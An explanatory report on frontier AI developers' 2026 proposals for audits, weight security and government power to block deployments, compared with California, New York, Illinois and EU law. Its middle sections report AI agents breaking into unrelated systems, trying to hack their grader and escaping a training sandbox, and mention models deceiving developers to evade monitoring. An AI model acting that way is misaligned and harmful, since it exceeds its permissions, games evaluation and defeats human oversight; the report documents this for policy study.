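# Frontier AI developers' proposals for independent audits, security requirements and government power to block deployments

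## What do these proposals ask for?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In 2026 the companies that build such models published detailed proposals for how governments should regulate them. The proposals share four requests. Developers would have to publish summaries of their safety tests, let outside experts evaluate their models regularly, and protect the models and the computer systems that train them against theft. The government would have some role when a model is too dangerous to deploy (put into use).

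Publication makes it harder for a company to keep secret a danger it has found. Outside evaluation is meant to catch dangers that the company missed or convinced itself were not real. Security keeps criminals and foreign governments from copying a model and running it without its safeguards. Government power to block a release is for cases in which the danger is plain but the company wants to release the model anyway, perhaps because a competitor is about to release a similar one.

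The two most complete proposals are OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on June 2, and Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published the same month. They differ on the government's role. Under OpenAI's proposal, a federal body would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release them. Anthropic wants the government to have legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments, with options including fines, bans on new deployments and limits on models already in use.

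Both companies have since asked for more. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), called for legal speed limits on AI development, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

OpenAI wants the federal body to be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the US Commerce Department. CAISI already does some of this work by agreement, as when Anthropic submits its systems to CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute before deployment. The White House favored a different agency that week. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that an executive order put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating the risks.

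Neither proposal would bind every AI company. A covered developer is a company that a given law or proposal applies to, usually determined by how much computation it used to train a model. Computation is counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Anthropic would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP (ten million billion billion) to train, provided the company also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Developers can count computation, but it is only a rough proxy for danger, and Anthropic concedes that the amount needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time.

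The proposals address catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to death, injury or damage on a very large scale. Each law and proposal sets its own thresholds. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic took a draft bill to Congress in the autumn that would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.

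Anthropic's June framework lists four sources of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research, in which AI systems develop new AI systems. Automated research is on the list mainly because it could amplify the other three. When each system helps build a better successor, people in the field call the process recursive self-improvement. OpenAI thinks this may become the defining safety problem of the coming decade.

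Neither proposal covers other disputes about AI, such as how to protect children who use chatbots. Both companies would leave child protection to the states. They disagree about when federal law should preempt, or override, state laws on frontier safety. OpenAI wants Congress to preempt state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework exists. Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own proposal.

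### From training to release

Training a frontier model often takes months on a very large number of processors, which adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone who copies the files containing the weights can run the model without the developer. The weights are therefore at risk of theft as soon as training has made them useful, which may be long before the public hears of the model. OpenAI's security requirement specifically covers these unreleased weights. Anthropic's is broader, covering the whole development environment, including the training systems and trusted partners' access.

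The developer tests the model during and after training, and at some point its own staff start to use it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organization that developed it. The system is then past development and doing real work, often with fewer safeguards than customers would see. Companies keep "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request, and they may let an internal system change the company's code or launch training runs. Kwon and Casper also argue that outsiders should care about this stage even if every released product is safe, because what a company does with its best model in private shapes what it can sell later, and how soon.

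OpenAI and Anthropic publicly release their strongest models by selling access to them while keeping the weights on servers they control, so they can still restrict or withdraw a model after release. A company that publishes the weights for anyone to download gives up that option. Even when a model is only available through a paid service, outsiders can partly copy it through distillation, which involves asking it a large number of questions and training another model on the answers.

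| Stage | Who can test the model | How others can take it | What a government could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer | Intruders or insiders copy the weights | The training itself |
| Internal deployment | The developer, and evaluators with access to unreleased models | Same as above | Use inside the company |
| Shortly before release | The developer, independent evaluators, CAISI | Same as above, plus theft from evaluators | The release |
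| After release | Anyone with an account, in addition | Same as above, plus distillation | Further access and use |

The proposals correspond to different rows of this table. Under OpenAI's proposal, a mandatory CAISI evaluation would come shortly before public release, and separate periodic assessments would cover powerful internal deployments. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would let the government go to court to halt development, internal deployment or external use.

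Anthropic's position is less clear. Its framework would let an agency prohibit the "deployment" of further models, and elsewhere refers to models that a developer "deploys internally", so the ban could cover use inside the company, though the framework does not say so explicitly. This ambiguity is common. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, found that in most cases "deploy" could be read to mean more than public or commercial release.

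Developers would also publish three kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's standing document on how it tests for catastrophic risks and decides whether to deploy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary example. A system card accompanies a particular model and summarises its tests, capabilities and safeguards. A risk report covers all of a developer's models together and estimates the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Under Anthropic's proposal, a risk report would appear at least every six months and would have to include any model in internal use that is substantially riskier than those on sale. Regular risk reports would be new, but California and New York already require safety frameworks and system cards, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* points out.

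### Evaluations, audits and the power to block

People in this debate use "audit" and "evaluation" loosely, though the terms mean different things. An independent evaluation is an outside body's own assessment of how dangerous a developer's models are. Under Anthropic's proposal, the evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report, work with its most capable models, question the developer, and then publish a review stating whether it disagrees with the developer about the level of risk.

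A compliance audit is an outside check that the developer did what the law or its own safety framework says. A company with a weak enough framework could pass even if its model were dangerous, and skipping a report could make it fail even if its model were harmless. Companies also rewrite their frameworks, which changes the standard for any audit based on them. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

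OpenAI asks for compliance audits and separate technical assessments. Large developers would hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, including their internal controls and governance. Organizations certified by CAISI would carry out periodic technical assessments, in addition to CAISI's own evaluation before release. Anthropic asks for evaluation but not compliance audits. Instead, each developer would certify to a government agency every year that it had followed its own framework, with civil penalties for material misrepresentation.

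Some writers, including Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "auditing" to mean that a third party both verifies a developer's safety claims and judges its systems and practices against standards. Because not everyone uses the word this way, it helps to check what a promised audit would cover. Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have told the White House that they will each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

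A blocking power is legal authority to prevent, suspend or restrict a deployment. The developer may release a model unless the government intervenes, whereas under licensing it must first get a regulator's approval. If the regulator does nothing, the model can be released under a blocking power but not under licensing.

Both ideas are now before Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares bills including Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would create a licensing regime, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before internal or external deployment and would let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

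Comparisons with other industries can blur the distinction between licensing and other forms of regulation. Amodei has likened the regulation he wants to the rules for cars, airplanes and drugs, and wrote that the release of unsafe models "should be blocked or reversed", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But US law doesn't regulate these products in the same way. A new drug needs the regulator's approval before it can be sold, which is licensing. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator can order a recall later. Anthropic's June framework is closer to the rule for cars. It also suggests exploring licences for evaluators, which is separate from licensing models.

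### How the requests depend on one another

In the review procedure that Anthropic sketches, the regulator would work from system cards, risk reports and the evaluators' reviews. One possible safeguard would forbid it to seek penalties or bans based on its own assessment of the risk. If the documents lack detail about a danger, the regulator would have little basis for blocking a deployment.

OpenAI's proposal relies even more on publication. CAISI could only make recommendations, so the pressure on a developer would come from having to disclose what the evaluation found and how the developer responded. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, says federal testing is meant to prevent harm before it occurs. An evaluation that cannot stop a release prevents harm only if the developer follows the recommendations.

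Evaluators need access to produce good findings. Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone cannot justify trust in a developer, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Public documents rarely show the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. The problem is worst when a company deploys a model internally, because there are no customers, user reports or press coverage to alert a regulator. Kwon and Casper call this circular, because oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. Anthropic's framework partly addresses this by making an evaluator's lack of time or access a violation that the agency could act on.

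Access is also useless without people to use it, so the effect of the CAISI evaluation requirement in OpenAI's blueprint would depend largely on CAISI's budget. The evaluation would become mandatory only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. If CAISI then missed its deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Theft of a model's weights can undermine the other requirements. A ban on deployment binds the developer, but someone who has copied the weights can ignore it, run the model without filters and train it to stop refusing requests. A model that the government has judged too dangerous to release would still be on the developer's servers, and it is probably the one an attacker would most want to steal.

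Evaluation and security also conflict to some extent. Each outside body that can use a model with reduced safeguards gives people another way to steal or misuse it. Anthropic would therefore require evaluators to maintain protections proportionate to their access. That could be hard for them to do, since Anthropic itself says that no mature system of independent evaluators exists yet and that some of the organizations that might do the work are only getting started.

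## Which developers have made proposals, and how have their positions changed?

OpenAI asked for stricter rules in 2023 than it does now. That May, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licenses. He also suggested independent audits. The same month, Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which proposed licenses for the most capable models and for the data centers that run them.

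Congress did not create a licensing agency, and by 2025 OpenAI's position had changed. In March 2025, responding to a White House request for ideas, it proposed that the federal government preempt state AI laws and offer developers a voluntary partnership instead. Two months later, Altman returned to the Senate and warned against rules that would hold American companies back (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*).

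Altman has since said he expected Congress to set up a "basic framework" after his 2023 testimony. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), he attributed Congress's inaction to the pace of the technology and the difficulty of regulating the right things without slowing innovation. His own 2025 testimony probably made action less likely.

### Anthropic moves beyond disclosure

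Anthropic was more cautious than OpenAI about government power in these early years. In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. Anthropic said in July that it would support the bill only if it were amended. It objected mainly that the state could act against a developer before any harm had occurred, and preferred to make companies liable for catastrophes they caused. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should make such rules, and Newsom vetoed it.

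A year later, Anthropic was still asking for little more than disclosure. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed that the largest developers publish a safety framework and a system card, and certify that they were following the framework. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower protections would apply. The proposal did not require outside evaluators or give the government any power over releases. Anthropic thought rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive" because evaluation methods go out of date within months. Disclosure would give policymakers evidence about whether they needed to go further.

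Amodei's position had changed little by January 2026, when he wrote in an essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) that "the right place to start is with transparency legislation".

Anthropic next changed its own safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says that Anthropic cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. For AI that can automate most research, for example, those recommendations call for security that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat. Anthropic's own plan is to complete ambitious research projects on how to achieve that level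 of security.

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concludes in the policy that the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers, deciding which of them must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. The change weakened Anthropic's promises while strengthening its case for regulation. A critic could fairly say that the company gave up a commitment it controlled in favor of a law that might never pass.

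By June, Anthropic had decided that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and was asking for enforcement before harm occurs, which it had objected to less than two years earlier. It pointed to its model Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities that year, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic wanted the government to have authority beyond current law and the bills then in Congress, with fines that would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

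The June framework keeps some of the earlier caution. Developers would still run most of the tests, and Anthropic said that policymakers could start with lighter regulation and adapt it as models and evaluators improved.

### OpenAI returns to mandatory rules

OpenAI began returning to its earlier position before its June blueprint. By April 2026, it had published policy ideas that included auditing, incident reporting and government restrictions on some uses of AI. Fortune (2026) quoted Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode calling these good ideas, while other critics dismissed the document as cover for avoiding regulation.

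The blueprint proposed making several of these ideas legal requirements, building on state laws in California, New York and Illinois. But it did not revive the 2023 licensing proposal. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a passage explicitly stating that CAISI's role is "not to approve or block deployments". Mowshowitz thought the document exceeded expectations. He also doubted that a bad test result would have as little effect as the text implies. If the result were alarming enough, he argued, national security officials would act with or without specific authority, and the company would comply without a formal order. He may be right, but the decision would then depend on informal pressure, which neither the public nor a court could easily check.

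In July, OpenAI welcomed independent audits in state law but warned states against "mission creep". Lehane wrote that states should not conduct highly technical reviews or manage major national security risks, because federal experts have better access and resources.

On September 9 OpenAI went further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). It called for mandatory national safety requirements, to be passed before Congress adjourned, and endorsed four California bills:

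- SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organizations to assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence.
- SB 1119 would protect children and teenagers who use companion chatbots.
- AB 1864 would make companies that synthesize genes follow federal screening standards.

Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities. The endorsement of SB 813 is the most notable, given what OpenAI had said in July. The company still preferred federally required technical assessments but now accepted that California could start building the system in the meantime. Newsom signed two of the four bills that month.

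OpenAI also wanted the law to require developers to monitor their models for misalignment, meaning behavior that violates what people intended or the limits they set. It said governments should agree on safety standards for when development must slow or stop. It did not say which authority would order a developer to stop, and it did not propose giving CAISI the power that OpenAI had ruled out in June.

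### The summer's incidents and the call to slow down

Between the June and September proposals, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software and other tools) broke into computer systems without permission. The best known case involved OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

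Other developers reported incidents similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic said on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. Meta's models also accessed or tried to access external systems during testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

The June proposals came before the incidents, but the incidents help explain what followed. Amodei gives two reasons for wanting to slow AI development: the Hugging Face attack and the fact that AI had begun to speed up AI research. He worries that within six to twelve months, a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast is based on a single incident, but an attack on a real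 company is better evidence of loss of control than anything available when Altman testified in 2023.

Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had changed its position after its agents went rogue. OpenAI's own explanation, in Lehane's September article, instead stressed the capabilities of its latest model, Astra, and early evidence that AI was accelerating research. The article did propose that developers promptly notify any organization whose security their models had circumvented, a rule that would cover the Hugging Face case.

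Employees of the leading developers made a proposal of their own at about the same time as their companies. Their July 28 statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed. OpenAI and Anthropic then backed the statement as companies, according to Notebookcheck. The signatories sought the government's help because no developer thought slowing down alone was viable. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this problem to the prisoner's dilemma.

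In his first essay, published on September 12, Amodei proposed three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and governments would require this of companies that did not volunteer. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. He noted that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support. (Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.) Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

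Altman agreed within hours. A few days later, he said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman: OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow AI down*. Both men made the case for international cooperation to the United Nations that month.

### What the November statements ask of government

On November 30 both companies published new proposals, and the two are further apart than the June ones on the role of government.

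Amodei set out five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how quickly AI could be used to improve itself and how far capabilities could advance beyond safety. Parekh (2026) summarises the details in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. Risk assessment would start when a company begins to train a model or use it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for dangerous capabilities, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. Amodei wanted a defined administrative process for such decisions so that they would not be arbitrary or secret.

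As a limit on AI self-improvement, Amodei suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). Anthropic itself adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, which could increase later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

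Parekh, a former Goldman Sachs analyst, thinks the powers Amodei proposed come close to requiring a licence to train models, because an agency could stop a model that was too capable for its safeguards even if it posed no imminent risk. If that reading is right, Amodei's proposal goes well beyond Anthropic's June framework, which asked for power to block or deter dangerous deployments but not training.

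Anthropic also became less willing to accept federal preemption of state law. In June it would have accepted preemption in return for a strong enough federal law. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Under his proposal, states could go further in most areas, and a company that had complied with the law could still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness.

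Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ask much less of government in their statement. Developers would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the statement does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to a developer that exceeded it. Parekh adds that the statement mentions no role for government.

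OpenAI had not withdrawn its September call for mandatory rules, so the two documents may be meant to work together. But the limits are OpenAI's most ambitious proposal and, as they stand, only the developers would enforce them.

### Google, Microsoft and the other developers

Like OpenAI, Google asked for preemption in 2025. Its submission to the White House that March supported federal legislation to prevent a patchwork of state laws on frontier AI. By July 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis had published a plan for regulation. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all propose having independent outsiders test frontier models before release. All three also want a single, US-led body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it considers too dangerous.

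The last point makes the companies sound more united than they were, since OpenAI's June blueprint had ruled out giving CAISI such a power. Altman later proposed an international forum that would make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", in words that Lehane quotes. Withholding a model from a country that breaks the rules is very different from stopping OpenAI from releasing one. Amodei, by contrast, wanted a federal agency, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block a release outright.

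On November 30 Hassabis also endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. He said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right", a statement that commits Google to very little.

Microsoft's most specific request is still its 2023 licensing plan. Mustafa Suleyman, the company's head of AI, told Axios in late 2026 that "there is no path forward without regulation", but he did not specify what kind in the remarks that VandeHei and Allen quote.

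The positions of Meta, xAI and Amazon are clearest from their responses to other people's proposals. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, saying it went beyond what the law required. A year later Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed "Pacing the Frontier", though an employee's signature does not bind the company. Amazon signed the whole European code, while Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Musk also supported the direction of Amodei's September essay.

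Nvidia is a different case because it mainly sells the chips that other companies use to train their models. In 2025 it publicly opposed building remote "kill switches" into its chips. These switches would have given governments one way to stop a model from running. Nvidia also has a commercial stake in how governments slow AI down. Amodei had considered limiting the computation used for research, but by November he preferred capability thresholds. Parekh notes that a limit on computation would directly reduce demand for chips, whereas capability thresholds would not.

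These are reactions and general statements, and none is detailed enough on audits, protection of model weights or blocking deployments to compare closely with the June proposals.

### Do the companies want rules that suit them?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules written for its own benefit. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that compliance is a fixed cost that a large developer with one family of models can absorb, but that the many businesses making small custom models cannot.

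If the law kept the thresholds in Anthropic's June framework, though, most of those businesses would fall well below them. Lehane likewise says OpenAI's proposed rules should apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, not to startups. The cost would fall mainly on companies growing large enough to challenge the leaders. Some safety advocates object to the exemptions, arguing that small models can be dangerous too, particularly if anyone can download them and remove the safeguards.

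A better version of this criticism is that companies ask for rules they already follow. The Next Web said this of OpenAI's September list, and it is true of several items. In the article where he calls for mandatory monitoring, Lehane says that OpenAI already monitors Astra's full activity and requires an alignment evaluation before wider internal use. OpenAI would have to change little to comply with such a law, while a newer competitor might have to build a whole department.

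But a company that sincerely wanted its competitors to be as careful as itself would ask for the same law. A company's positions on rules that would constrain it are more informative. OpenAI's record on such rules is mixed. It supports audits and backed California bills that it had earlier declined to endorse. But it also asked for preemption of state laws on frontier risks, and its proposals would not give the federal evaluator a veto. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said nothing about a proposal from Florida's attorney general to let the state suspend an AI company's operations.

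The political spending of OpenAI's leaders is harder to reconcile with its proposals. Brockman has been the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political action committee that campaigns against state AI rules, and people regard Lehane as a force behind it, according to Fortune. The group has campaigned against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who wrote New York's RAISE Act, which OpenAI now lists among the laws it has supported. The Next Web says the money is Brockman's, not the company's, and a person could support some state laws while opposing others. Still, a legislator deciding whether to sponsor a similar bill would probably pay more attention to the campaign against Bores than to an OpenAI blog post.

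Anthropic has also spent money on politics, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Anthropic's *Policy* page calls for strict controls on exports of advanced chips to authoritarian countries and for protection against distillation, both of which would help its business by holding back competitors. These measures may be good for security, but Anthropic would have a commercial reason to want them even if they were not.

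The companies reply that the current arrangement already concentrates power. Lehane argues that frontier developers largely write their own rules today, and that democratic standards with independent checks would take some of that power away from them. Amodei says that Anthropic has argued for regulation even when this led to accusations of regulatory capture. His November position is hard to explain as self-protection because it would let the government stop Anthropic's training runs, leave the company open to lawsuits and allow states to impose stricter rules. However, a slowdown that bound everyone could still preserve the current leaders' advantage.

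Both companies can also point to delays they accepted without a law requiring them. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from the isolated environment where it was being trained, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. Outsiders can't easily tell how much either delay hurt the company, or how much of that time it would have needed anyway to fix its systems.

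Mowshowitz worries less about motives than about the bargain in OpenAI's blueprint, in which Congress would override state laws in return for modest federal requirements. He fears that lobbying could weaken those requirements before they passed, that the administration could decline to enforce them, and that Congress might not return to the subject. He said he could accept OpenAI's position if the political committees that OpenAI supports also adopted it.

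## What are frontier developers already required to do?

Congress has not passed a law on the safety of frontier models, so most binding rules for American developers come from three states and the European Union. The state laws mainly require disclosure. The EU also requires developers to reduce the risks they find, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to restrict or withdraw a model. The US government has no comparable law, but in June it forced Anthropic to take its best models offline and persuaded OpenAI to delay a launch.

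The state laws stay close to what large developers were already doing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that the most ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Anthropic says in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that California's law turns practices that responsible developers already follow into obligations, so that they can't quietly abandon them when competition intensifies.

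### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 1, 2026. It applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the threshold in Anthropic's June framework. Its strictest requirements apply to "large frontier developers", which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as companies with gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

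A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must cover how the company tests for catastrophic risk, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it handles the risks of using models internally. When the company releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The public doesn't see those summaries, and companies can redact trade secrets from the documents they publish.

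SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic later used the same figures in its draft federal bill.

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring count only if the behavior shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI's duty to report that incident would probably have depended on the deception clause.

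The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties. It is unlikely to deter a company that expects to gain much from an early release, although a public finding that the company broke its own safety rules might harm it more than the fine.

SB 53 does not require outside audits. An earlier version of the bill would have required them every year from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law therefore has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law does ban retaliation against employees who report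 serious dangers, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

The law also lets developers decide how demanding their frameworks are. Anthropic publishes its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. Anthropic's separate *Responsible Scaling Policy* remains voluntary and can go further. By Anthropic's account, dropping a commitment from the voluntary policy, as the company did in February, would not by itself break California law.

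The fullest study of SB 53 since it took effect is *Trust but Verify*, which Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues published through the Carnegie Endowment in November 2026. It is mainly a guide to implementing the law, not a count of which companies complied. The authors call SB 53 "a critical first step" and think its main value is producing evidence for later policy, because legislating too early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

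They say California still needs to expand its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. Some basic questions were also still open after a year, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. One of the authors now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic.

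It is too early to say whether the law has made anyone safer. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymized summary of incidents until 2027. So far the public has only a set of company documents. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues would judge the law partly by whether government bodies can check those documents.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and made the law similar to SB 53, with the same computation and revenue thresholds.

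New York will be stricter than California in some respects. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and the attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. Like California, New York does not require outside audits.

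Illinois has enacted a third law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. SB 315 appears to be the only one of the three that also requires outside audits. In July, OpenAI welcomed independent audits in state law, probably referring to this requirement.

The American Enterprise Institute thinks regulation should start with mandatory transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable argument for letting companies write their own frameworks, but a weaker one against audits, since an auditor can check a company against whatever framework it has at the time.

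### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That is a tenth of California's threshold, and the Act sets no minimum revenue for developers. The European Commission can also give a model that designation if its training took less computation but its capabilities are comparable.

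The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce any systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. The duty to reduce risk is the biggest difference from SB 53. A company that publishes a weak framework and follows it has largely complied with California law, but in Europe the Commission could object that its safeguards are inadequate.

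These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027.

A voluntary Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, details how companies can meet the Act's requirements. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply, while those that refuse, as Meta did, must show compliance another way. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a signatory sends a report on its risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Code also shortens the deadlines for reporting incidents. For instance, signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days, even if no one is hurt.

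Signatories must also bring in independent external evaluators, unless their model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they looked for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The second exception may matter a good deal while there are so few qualified evaluators.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and require access to a model, including its source code. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can call on the developer to reduce that risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it.

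The Act uses the word "request" for all of these measures, but a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

The authority that Anthropic wants the US government to have already exists in Europe, and Anthropic is subject to it. The European Commission can stop a company from offering a model to customers in Europe, but it can't stop the company from using the model at its American offices or selling it elsewhere.

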